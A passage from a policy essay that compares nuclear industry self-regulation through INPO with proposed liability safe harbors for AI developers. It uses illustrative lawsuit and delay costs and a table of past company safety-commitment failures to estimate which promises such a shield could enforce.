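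No one can say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every plant joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Much of the praise also comes from people who worked for INPO or its members. Still, Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, consider INPO a success, which they attribute to thorough monitoring and strong incentives. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a nuclear consultant says INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does."

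#### Could AI developers copy it?

The nuclear example partly supports the exchange, because the Price-Anderson Act is itself a liability shield. Victims of an accident can collect only from the insurance and the industry's contributions, unless Congress provides more. The strictest voluntary scheme on record therefore developed in an industry with limited liability. But under that limit each company had to help pay for its competitors' accidents, whereas under Ball's safe harbor a careless developer would often pay nothing even for harm from its own model.

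Legislators could build this feature into an AI scheme. If the six companies that signed the September accord had to raise $13 billion between them after a catastrophe, each would owe about $2.2 billion. Anthropic would then have a strong financial interest in how well Meta tested its models, which would make the president's prediction that the companies would police each other more believable. Ball's collective penalty is a weaker version because it affects only developers that share a certifier.

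A voluntary scheme like the utilities' would probably not work as well for AI, because utilities were not racing each other. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival, and state regulators often let utilities pass the cost of safety on to customers. Utilities could also show each other their methods without giving away a commercial advantage. A frontier developer that delays a model for a month may lose customers for good, and it would hesitate to let a competitor's engineers inspect its laboratory.

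### Which failures would a liability shield have prevented?

Unlike the White House, Seoul and September schemes, a shield from lawsuits gives a developer something to lose if it breaks its promises. The loss grows with the number of lawsuits it expects. In the earlier made-up example, Ball's safe harbor saved the developer $3.5 million on each lawsuit like the hospital's. If the developer expects 40 such lawsuits a year, losing its certificate for a year would cost it $140 million.

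At $65 million a week, that is enough to make the developer accept a delay of about two weeks. A three-month pause would cost $845 million, and the developer would have to expect about 240 such lawsuits a year before the shield was worth that much. A shield could therefore get developers to keep modest promises, but probably not the ones that would matter most if a model turned out to be extremely dangerous.

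| What went wrong | Would a shield have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Seoul signatories published no framework | Probably, for those that American victims could sue | Publishing a framework is cheap compared with the lawsuits |
| Companies gave no evidence that they protected their weights | In part | A certifier could check security in private, but no company can yet stop the most capable state hackers |
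| Responsible Care's members improved no faster than others | Probably, with strict audits | A company that did nothing would lose its protection |
| OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival did | Only for inexpensive safeguards | A certifier could forbid it, but OpenAI could leave if complying cost too much |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Probably not | A long pause costs far more than the shield saves, and some of the safeguards needed other companies or the government |
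| Meta refused to sign Europe's code | Unclear | Meta thought the code demanded more than the law, and might think the same of a certifier |

A liability shield has an advantage over promises that depend on a company's reputation, because it becomes more valuable as a model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a developer expects 120 lawsuits a year instead of 40 because its next model is so good at hacking. The certificate would then be worth $420 million a year, enough to justify a delay of more than six weeks. But the shield's value rises this way only if the developer expects courts to hold it liable and the damages are small enough for it to pay.

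The bills also make it easy for developers to leave. Under Ohio's HB 628, a developer that quit to release a new model early would keep its protection for injuries that happened before it quit. It could go without a certificate while the race was closest, then apply for a new one once it had secured its lead.

Legislators could discourage developers from leaving the scheme to avoid a safeguard. They could require developers to commit for several years, or cancel the protection for past injuries when a developer leaves for that reason. Either rule would improve compliance among the developers that joined, but it would also make joining riskier. A developer that wasn't sure it could keep its promises in a close race would have a good reason not to join.
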